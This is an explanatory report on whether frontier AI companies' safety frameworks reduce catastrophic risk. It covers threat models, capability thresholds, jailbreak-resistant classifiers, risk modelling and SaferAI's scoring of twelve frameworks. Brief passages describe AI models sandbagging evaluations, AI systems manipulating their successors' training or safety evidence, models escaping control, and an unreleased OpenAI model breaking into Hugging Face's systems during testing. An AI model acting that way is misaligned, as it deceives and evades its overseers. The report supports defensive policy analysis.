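# Do frontier AI safety frameworks reduce catastrophic risk? The evidence that their commitments work

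## What safety frameworks promise and what it means for them to work

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models (frontier models) explains how it will keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe. The company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections it will apply if it finds them. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and rules in California and the European Union now refer to them.

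METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework.

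Most of the twelve deal with the same few dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports in its survey *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that every member's framework covers at least two of three areas. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the worry is that a model could give a small group knowledge that only well-resourced states used to have. The second is cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control, which includes models that pursue aims their developers never gave them and models that automate AI research too fast for oversight to keep up. Some companies cover other dangers. Google DeepMind also includes harmful manipulation, and Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

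There is less agreement on how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, but acknowledges that this is somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic gives no number in its current policy and refers instead to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which is a much higher threshold.

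### From one policy to a dozen

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with a beta version that December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to produce frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, well short of the twenty signatories.

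The frameworks change often. The log kept by Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, and a ninth, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry. Google DeepMind is on the fourth version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), numbered 3.1, which it published on 17 April 2026.

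OpenAI's position is less clear. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to match the Californian and European rules and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Three months later it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training runs.

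These revisions matter because a small edit can change what a company has promised to protect against. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a single footnote of its policy, which removed sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model, from the scope of the security standard it was then preparing to meet. A judgement about whether the earlier version works would not apply to the later one.

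### The four parts

Alaga and colleagues divide a typical safety framework into risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance.

In risk identification, a company works out how its AI models could lead to a catastrophe. It produces a set of threat models, each describing who could use an AI model to cause a given harm and the steps they would take. In one of Meta's scenarios, small cells of people with low or moderate skill can reliably carry out complex laboratory work on biological agents. A company uses scenarios like this to set a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which it will require stronger protection.

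Risk assessment means gathering evidence about whether a model has reached that level. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Alaga and colleagues warned in 2024 that efforts to connect such tests with what people could do in the real world were at an early stage.

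Under risk mitigation, the company states which measures would be adequate at each level of capability. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Others limit what users can get from a deployed model. The company may also set red lines, points at which it will stop developing or deploying a model until it can make the model safe.

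Risk governance covers how a company makes sure it follows its policy and keeps the policy up to date. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group approves the threat models. Anthropic has authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed include measures for deployed models and some form of accountability, but only nine include capability thresholds and only eight include conditions for halting development.

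### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a specified threshold, the company will apply specified protections. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this form suits dangers that have not yet appeared. The company does not have to apply heavy protections until a model warrants them, but it decides in advance what will trigger them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an if-then commitment about known chemical and biological weapons. The condition is that a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The promised protections start with "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional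 Classifiers". These are separate AI models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also promises controls on which trusted users are exempt from the classifiers, a programme of hired and volunteer attackers who look for jailbreaks (ways of getting round the protections), and security measures. It promises to "maintain or improve" these protections, so in practice the condition has already been met.

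OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches this threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A higher threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards.

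These examples involve two judgements, and the Frontier Model Forum gives each its own kind of threshold. The company first decides whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the company then decides whether the model, with protections in place, is safe enough to deploy or train further. This second judgement is about residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations.

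The wording of the "then" in a commitment affects how one can test it. Anthropic's company plan is largely a list of measures, so Anthropic could carry out every item and still fail to stop a determined attacker. It says it cannot offer guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. OpenAI promises a result, which is to minimise risk sufficiently. That promise works almost by definition if the company keeps it, but the difficulty is whether anyone at the company can tell that the result has been achieved.

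### Credibility

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric so that governments, researchers and civil society could grade frameworks from A to F. Its first criterion is credibility, or how likely a framework is to hold risks to "an acceptable level" if the company follows it. Graders judge this by using three indicators to assess the evidence behind the company's main choices, including its threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards.

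**Causal pathways.** A clear chain of steps should connect the parts of the framework to the goal of keeping risk acceptable. The chain should be logically consistent and rest on reasonable assumptions. For the Anthropic commitment above, the classifiers would have to stop a would-be attacker from getting help, and that lack of help would have to prevent the weapon from being built.

**Empirical evidence.** Do controlled experiments or relevant case studies support the chain? Peer review and successful replication make such evidence stronger. Alaga and colleagues expected that there would often be no such evidence yet, because frameworks are new and academic publishing is slow. They also cautioned that findings from other fields might not apply to AI.

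**Expert opinion.** Do scholars and practitioners in AI safety or governance agree that the chain is credible?

This scheme ranks expert opinion below empirical evidence. Alaga and colleagues treat expert agreement as weak evidence that a framework is effective, because consensus may be hard to reach and experts who agree may share a bias. Another reason for the ranking is that, where nobody has run the experiments, experts are mostly assessing the same reasoning that the company or the grader already has, so their agreement is not equivalent to a set of independent tests. It can still be useful, particularly if the experts know of attacks or failures that the company has overlooked.

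According to the rubric, wide agreement suggests that a framework represents the state of the art, which does not mean it is good enough. Alaga and colleagues call credibility an objective measure that need not match existing best practice. For example, they say the ideal framework might be closer to training no frontier models at all until someone can formally verify their safety. If so, a company could adopt every practice the industry recommends and rank first among its competitors, yet still have a framework that would not keep risk acceptable.

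"Objective" can mislead here because it can describe either the fact being judged or the way it is judged. Whether a framework would keep risk down is a fact about the world, whatever graders believe. But Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their rubric's criteria are hard to measure objectively and depend on judgement calls. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about whether a framework would keep risk down, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

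"Acceptable" is harder to define because no universal standard exists. Each developer decides how much risk to accept and what to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between a fixed historical baseline, such as OpenAI's tools of 2021, and the marginal risk that one model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. With a marginal baseline, total risk may keep rising as each new model adds a little, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Two frameworks could therefore both meet their developers' own standards and permit very different amounts of risk. A framework could also lower the risk considerably and still leave it too high. It therefore makes sense to ask how far the commitments would reduce the risk, as well as whether they would bring it below the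 company's own threshold.

Besides credibility, the rubric includes robustness, which is how well a framework allows for mistakes. For example, a company might apply protections before a model reaches the threshold, or use several methods so that one can fail without disaster. Credibility and robustness together make up what Alaga and colleagues call effectiveness.

### Working, being followed and being checked

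Effectiveness is easy to confuse with adherence and assurance. Adherence is whether the company will do what it has promised, which depends on whether the commitments are feasible, whether staff have reasons to comply, and whether the people in charge of safety have the resources and independence they need. Assurance is whether outsiders can establish that the framework would work and that the company is following it.

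Evidence about adherence can be of little use in judging effectiveness. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported completing one round of tests three days late. That lapse hardly bears on whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. A company could also meet every deadline in a framework whose thresholds are badly set. Assurance can be missing even when a company adheres to its framework and the framework is effective. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes as an improvement overall, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That objection is about what outsiders can check, and the internal judgement might be excellent.

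To assess effectiveness, this report provisionally assumes that companies keep their commitments. That is generous, because some commitments may turn out to be impossible to keep if the technology they require does not exist when a model crosses the threshold. Alaga and colleagues treat this problem as a matter of feasibility, which they place under adherence. It most weakens promises of results, which look very strong when one assumes they will be fulfilled.

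In their rubric, Alaga and colleagues ask whether a company explains its main choices, such as why it thinks certain measures are adequate for a given level of capability. They call these explanations rationales and place them under transparency, which is part of assurance. A framework could therefore work even if the company doesn't publish its rationales, perhaps because it keeps its analysis private for security reasons. A carefully argued framework could still fail if the actual attackers differ from those it describes. Missing rationales do make credibility harder to judge, because graders must reconstruct the causal pathway and guess at the company's assumptions.

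## The causal chain from a commitment to an averted catastrophe

A company might promise to put classifiers around a model once the model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. For that promise to prevent an attack, the attacker must use a route the company anticipated. The company's tests must reveal the model's ability before it becomes dangerous. The classifiers must then stop the attacker, who must also fail to get the same help elsewhere. If any of these conditions is not met, the attack can go ahead even if the company keeps its promise.

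### Where each link can break

A company can prepare only for dangers it has imagined. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer list three AI abilities that could each be enough to develop an engineered pathogen: hands-on knowledge of biology, a strong ability to learn new skills, and good long-term planning and delegation (*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*). A company that tests only for knowledge of biology would miss the other two.

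Threat models can also go out of date. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can read very long inputs. Such a model might help a user make a weapon by drawing on material supplied in the prompt, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. The paper recommends that testers search for dangers without a set list, so that the company can revise its threat models.

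Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model may fail a hard biology test only because it had poor instructions or the wrong tools, and users may later get better results from it. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campos and colleagues therefore ask testers to try as hard to draw out an ability as a real attacker would. Tests can also come too late. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, but Collman and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a smaller increase could take a model past a threshold.

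Even a perfect test is of little use if the company has set the threshold too high. The threshold has to leave room for testing errors and for the time it takes to install protections, which can be long for strong security against theft. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one ability may cause little concern alone but a lot in combination with another. If a company sets a separate threshold for each ability, a model could already be dangerous while every score is below its threshold.

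The protections have to cover the relevant route to harm and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Classifiers on a public chatbot don't stop an employee from misusing a less restricted internal version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes this danger in its industry-wide recommendations, but only for models that can automate the work of large research teams.

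Finally, an attacker who can't get help from this model may try a rival's model with weaker safeguards, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a textbook or a willing expert. The company controls its own tests and safeguards but has little influence over whether these alternatives are available.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Say that an unprotected model would bring a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. Let *d* be the chance that the company detects the dangerous ability in time, *b* the share of dangerous attempts that its safeguards then block, and *s* the share of blocked attackers who succeed anyway by other means. If these are independent, the framework reduces the risk by this proportion:

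*d* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

With *d* = 0.9, *b* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.5, the answer is 0.36. The company has removed 36% of the risk.

| Case | *d* | *b* | *s* | Reduction | Remaining risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% | about 1 in 1,560 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | about 1 in 1,670 |
| Better safeguards | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 45% | about 1 in 1,800 |
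| Fewer alternatives | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 65% | about 1 in 2,840 |
| Better safeguards and fewer alternatives | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 80% | about 1 in 5,050 |

If safeguards block 99% of attempts instead of 80%, the number that get through falls by 95%, but the reduction in risk rises by only nine percentage points because half of the people the safeguards stop find another way. Removing those alternatives would reduce risk far more, though the company may be unable to do it.

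The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked question and try again. If safeguards block each try with a probability of 0.8 and the tries are independent, the chance that all ten tries fail is only about 11%. At 0.99, it is about 90%. For an attacker who tries ten times, raising the block rate from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore increases the reduction in risk from 5% to 41%. A company that publishes only its block rate per message leaves out the more important figure, the share of attackers it stops. It could increase that share by detecting repeated attempts and closing the account.

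The 36% reduction also depends on the company's threat models covering all of the risk. If they cover only 70% of it, the reduction falls to 25%.

### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying averages overstates the reduction if failures are more common where the danger is greatest. Collman and colleagues expect this because they think highly capable models will probably be able to sandbag, making tests least trustworthy after a dramatic leap in capability, when the risk is likely to be highest. Suppose the company misses one dangerous ability in ten, but the missed abilities account for half of the total risk. The effective value of *d* is then 0.5, and the reduction drops from 36% to 20%. Similarly, if skilled attackers are more likely both to get past the safeguards and to finish the weapon, blocking 80% of attempts removes less than 80% of the danger.

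Safeguards' failures can also be correlated with each other. Two filters that each let through 45% of attempts would together let through about 20% if they failed independently, which gives the *b* of 0.8 in the example. If the same jailbreaks defeat both, *b* is only 0.55.

Someone who steals the model avoids the safeguards altogether, so *b* is zero for that person, whatever the company has measured on its public product. The calculation would need a separate term for stolen copies. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument covering both use of their products and theft of the weights. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, it thinks such an argument would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American think tank.

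Some harms need no human attacker. Anthropic describes AI systems with wide access inside an AI company that could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence about their own safety. Because there is no attacker who could switch to a rival's model, *s* does not apply. A grader would have to ask whether monitoring catches the sabotage and whether the company can undo it. Detection is also harder because the model under test may be able to affect the result. Anthropic gives this as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will always meet its own recommended standard for such systems.

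### Working backwards from a risk tolerance

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, propose a formal version of this reasoning in reverse. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how good its safeguards must be.

The starting point is a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and put a number on its probability. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that had set an explicit tolerance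 of this kind.

The developer then needs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a score on a capability test, though it could come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator measures how well the protections are working, such as the number of jailbroken interactions a month or the level of security against theft. The developer pairs each threshold for a risk indicator with one for a control indicator. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must have level 3 security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

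Existing frameworks have pairs that look like the first half of that sentence, but they usually lack the second half, which gives the reason for choosing level 3. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that established standards base such criteria on explicit methods for determining tolerable risk, whereas frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. Campos and colleagues hold that the reason has to come from risk modelling. The developer breaks each route to harm into steps, estimates the probability of each step with the protections in place, and checks that the total is below the tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets the same requirement.

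Once the developer has fixed two of the three quantities, the third follows. In the invented example above, where *d* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, a company that will accept a risk of 1 in 1,500 a year must block at least 74% of attempts. If it will accept only 1 in 2,000, it would have to block 111%, which is impossible. Better safeguards could not bring the risk that low, so under the proposal the company would have to pause development.

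Campos and colleagues admit in a footnote that quantitative links like the one in their Cybench example are still hard to establish. On the control side, once a model is capable of causing serious harm by itself, they want positive evidence that it won't, from what they call assurance processes. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model.

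### From a test score to expected damage

SaferAI has since tried to build such a link for cybercrime. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), turned test scores into probabilities for use in a risk model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then estimated annual dollar losses for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

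For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Each step's probability is conditional on the success of the step before it, so the steps aren't treated as independent. They first used past incidents, threat intelligence and expert review to estimate losses in a world without useful AI. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty, either in Cybench or in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

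Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted made new estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed them, and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. A simulation then sampled repeatedly from the estimates to produce a range for the total loss.

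In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for phishing. Expected losses were much higher still for a model that could reliably do every task in the two tests. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This fall is probably at least partly an artefact. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled the average down.

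The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small businesses, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups agreed closely about the probability of each step but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline number of attackers without AI and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and hope experts will instead use them to find where they disagree.

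The calculation is also limited as a way to judge a safety framework because it estimates risk before mitigation. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous abilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. In the worked example, it would help estimate the 1 in 1,000 but gives no value for *b*. To estimate residual risk, a developer would have to account for the effect of its own safeguards.

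These estimates are hard to check against events because there is so little data on harm caused by AI. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues note that biological weapons are a partial exception, since the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. They also mention work by Halstead and Righetti, who estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI led to a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

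### The objection that nobody estimates what they miss

Collman and colleagues consider the lack of such estimates a basic fault in the frameworks. They reviewed five, published between December 2023 and March 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None included a process for estimating the probability that the company would fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect it, or have no adequate mitigation for it, or for estimating how much risk would remain after all available mitigations.

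Collman and colleagues argue that leaving the estimates out makes a framework sound more certain than anyone can be. They illustrate this by adding the missing qualifications, in braces, to sentences from the frameworks. For example, Google DeepMind's mitigations apply to models that "pose" risks of severe harm, which they changed to "{we assess to} pose". The company can act only on its own assessment, and a model that it has wrongly assessed as safe gets no extra protection. They also object to lists of identified risks, because even a long list doesn't show how much of the total it covers. They say that covering 99% of the weaknesses could mean succeeding 1% of the time against a system or person that actively searches for gaps.

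They propose that companies publish numerical risk estimates, even if these are guesses, as NASA does for catastrophic failures, and revise them as understanding improves. They expect that honest estimates would show the risk to be unacceptable, and suspect that companies avoid them for that reason. They offer little evidence about motives, but their objection doesn't depend on it, because a well-intentioned company could still be wrong about what its tests miss.

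The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear engineers can often base their risk estimates on how often components have failed, whereas AI developers have no such record and must rely on qualitative judgement or numbers from experts. A company can still make an if-then commitment without first establishing the probability of disaster.

This reply works if a company only wants to show that its commitments are worth having, because the proportional reduction in the worked example is the same whether the original risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the company would need to know the original risk. The reply is weakest on missed dangers, because an if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody notices that its condition is true, and so relies on detection just as heavily as a numerical estimate would.

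A company can allow for missed dangers without calculating their probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Acting on suspicion reduces the risk from an inconclusive test, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous ability that nobody suspects.

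### Which alternative world to compare with

The dispute over marginal risk also centres on the value of *s*. The harm a company does by weakening a safeguard depends on what attackers could have done anyway, and people disagree about which baseline to use for that comparison. Developers don't consistently say whether their baseline includes AI models already on the market, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

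Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

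In the terms of the worked example, the argument is that *s* has risen close to 1. If everyone the safeguards stop can get the same help from another model, the safeguards achieve nothing. Williams and colleagues argue that this holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely, since models with different strengths may be more useful in combination. The company would also have to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and it already has trouble judging its own.

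The argument is weaker for loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the overall risk, because the first doesn't make the second any safer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly says that marginal risk is usually the better measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. It also says that developers should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

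Even a correct estimate of marginal risk can lead to a bad collective result. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, with *d* still at 0.9 and *b* at 0.8. If only one company installs safeguards, perhaps 90% of the people it blocks succeed with the other model, and risk falls by about 7%. If both install them, perhaps only 10% succeed elsewhere, and risk falls by 65%. A company that assumes the other won't install safeguards could correctly estimate the 7% reduction and reasonably conclude that its own are hardly worth installing. If both companies reason this way, they forgo the 65% reduction they could have achieved together.

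Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. On that view, a company is responsible for its part in a danger even if the danger would exist without it.

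The forum post *marginal risk is bs* makes this argument too, comparing AI developers to laboratories that do dangerous virus research with poor security. It adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the total risk can't be very small. A commenter disputed this, and the arithmetic does depend on how high the risks are. If three developers each independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add about a third of the total risk. If each had an 80% chance, the third would add only about three percentage points of the 99% total. Another commenter replied that developers don't defend their work on these grounds, but think their presence improves the odds of a good outcome.

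Anthropic now makes a similar argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong mitigations, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow. But it also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

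Anthropic has also changed how its commitments depend on competitors. Its 2025 policy required safeguards but allowed Anthropic to lower them if a rival was careless. The current policy instead includes commitments to follow Anthropic's stricter industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If both companies in the two-company example made that promise, each would have a reason to install the safeguards if it could check what the other was doing, but both might keep waiting if neither could check.

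## How outside raters score whether mitigations are shown to work

The worked example used an invented number for *b*, the share of dangerous attempts that safeguards block. A company could instead measure *b*, publish the tests and argue that the result is high enough for the danger in question. SaferAI has checked every published framework for arguments of this kind and found fragments but no complete example.

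### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They support each score with quotations from the framework and their reasoning, and suggest an improvement. The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI calls them an aspirational benchmark, so it expected low scores.

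The scale runs from 0% to 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for decent information with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% are for increasingly thorough treatments. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance each count for a quarter of the total. One researcher made the initial scores for risk governance, another made them for the other three areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

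Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage on every criterion from its peers. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. SaferAI suspects that companies could borrow good governance from older industries and mostly haven't, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

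### The criteria that concern proof

Four of the 65 criteria bear directly on whether a company has shown that its mitigations work. Most of the others deal with different matters, such as who approves a release or whether staff can report concerns anonymously. This table gives each company's score on those four criteria and its overall score.

| Company | Overall | Proof that security meets its target | Proof that misuse safeguards meet their target | Evidence for measures against loss of control | Case that paired thresholds keep risk within tolerance |
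|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
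| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No company scored above 50% on any of the criteria for whether mitigations are shown to work. SaferAI concludes that no company proved its security measures or misuse safeguards sufficient for its own thresholds.

Scores for misuse safeguards vary the least. SaferAI wanted companies, for example, to say how much refusal training they need to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks and to cite the experiments that support the figure. Six companies fell well short of that and scored 25%. Anthropic and Meta commit to stress-testing their safeguards, though Meta's commitment covers only models it isn't considering for external release. Amazon and Microsoft promise to evaluate a model again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI lists ways it might measure how well safeguards work but doesn't commit to any of them.

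Part of the problem is that these tests have no pass mark. SaferAI looked for numerical standards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and gave no company a score above 10% for them. Without such a standard, a company that finds in a stress test that attackers get through 5% of the time can't tell from its own framework whether it passed.

OpenAI's 50% for measures against loss of control overstates its evidence that they work. The score is based on OpenAI's descriptions of what its safeguards against a misaligned model should achieve, for example that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. SaferAI itself says these descriptions are closer to goals for the model's behaviour than to measurable thresholds. It also gave OpenAI 50% for the same descriptions under a separate criterion, on whether the company had set targets for such measures, so they counted both as targets and as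 evidence of meeting them. On the first criterion, eight of the other eleven companies scored 0% and three scored 10%.

The last column bears most closely on whether a framework would keep risk acceptable. For full marks, a company would have to justify each pair of thresholds by risk modelling, as Campos and colleagues propose, and state how confident it is in the result. A comparison with competitors' standards doesn't count. Google DeepMind got the highest score because it gives reasons for the security level it attaches to each capability. For instance, it recommends much stronger security for a model able to speed up AI research because, it argues, anyone who stole the model could use it to build more powerful ones.

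That is a good reason for more security, but it doesn't establish how likely theft would be with the recommended security in place, or whether that likelihood would be low enough. Google DeepMind would have had trouble saying what was low enough, since SaferAI gave it 10% for defining the risk it is willing to accept.

When SaferAI's weights are multiplied out, these four criteria make up about 8% of the overall score, while governance makes up 25%. A company could in principle score 0% on all four and still reach about 92% overall.

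The ranking also changes if only these four criteria count, with their relative weights unchanged. Google DeepMind then leads with about 32%, followed by OpenAI with 30% and Amazon with 26%. Anthropic drops from first to fifth, with 16%. The exact order depends on the choice of criteria and weights. If the four count equally, OpenAI leads and Anthropic is fourth. If SaferAI's criteria on monitoring whether mitigations stay effective are added, Anthropic rises to third. But Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from governance and from how it tests models, and is little evidence of whether it has shown that its protections work.

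### How Amazon got its 50%

SaferAI scores how precisely a company defines its security measures separately from whether it proves they will be sufficient. Amazon's framework describes its security over nearly three pages, down to particular encryption standards, and SaferAI gave it 90% for precision. To score well on proof, a company must show, before a model reaches the relevant capability threshold, that the planned security will meet the target for that threshold, or at least give evidence that it probably will, with confidence levels. A company that only has a process for obtaining proof can get up to 50%.

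Amazon earned its score for a passage that describes using "formal methods to ensure correctness of security-critical components and subsystems". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its specification requires. SaferAI reasoned that Amazon could probably use them to prove in advance that its security measures are sufficient. Amazon also has a structured internal process for deciding whether they are. It therefore received the highest score available without actual proof.

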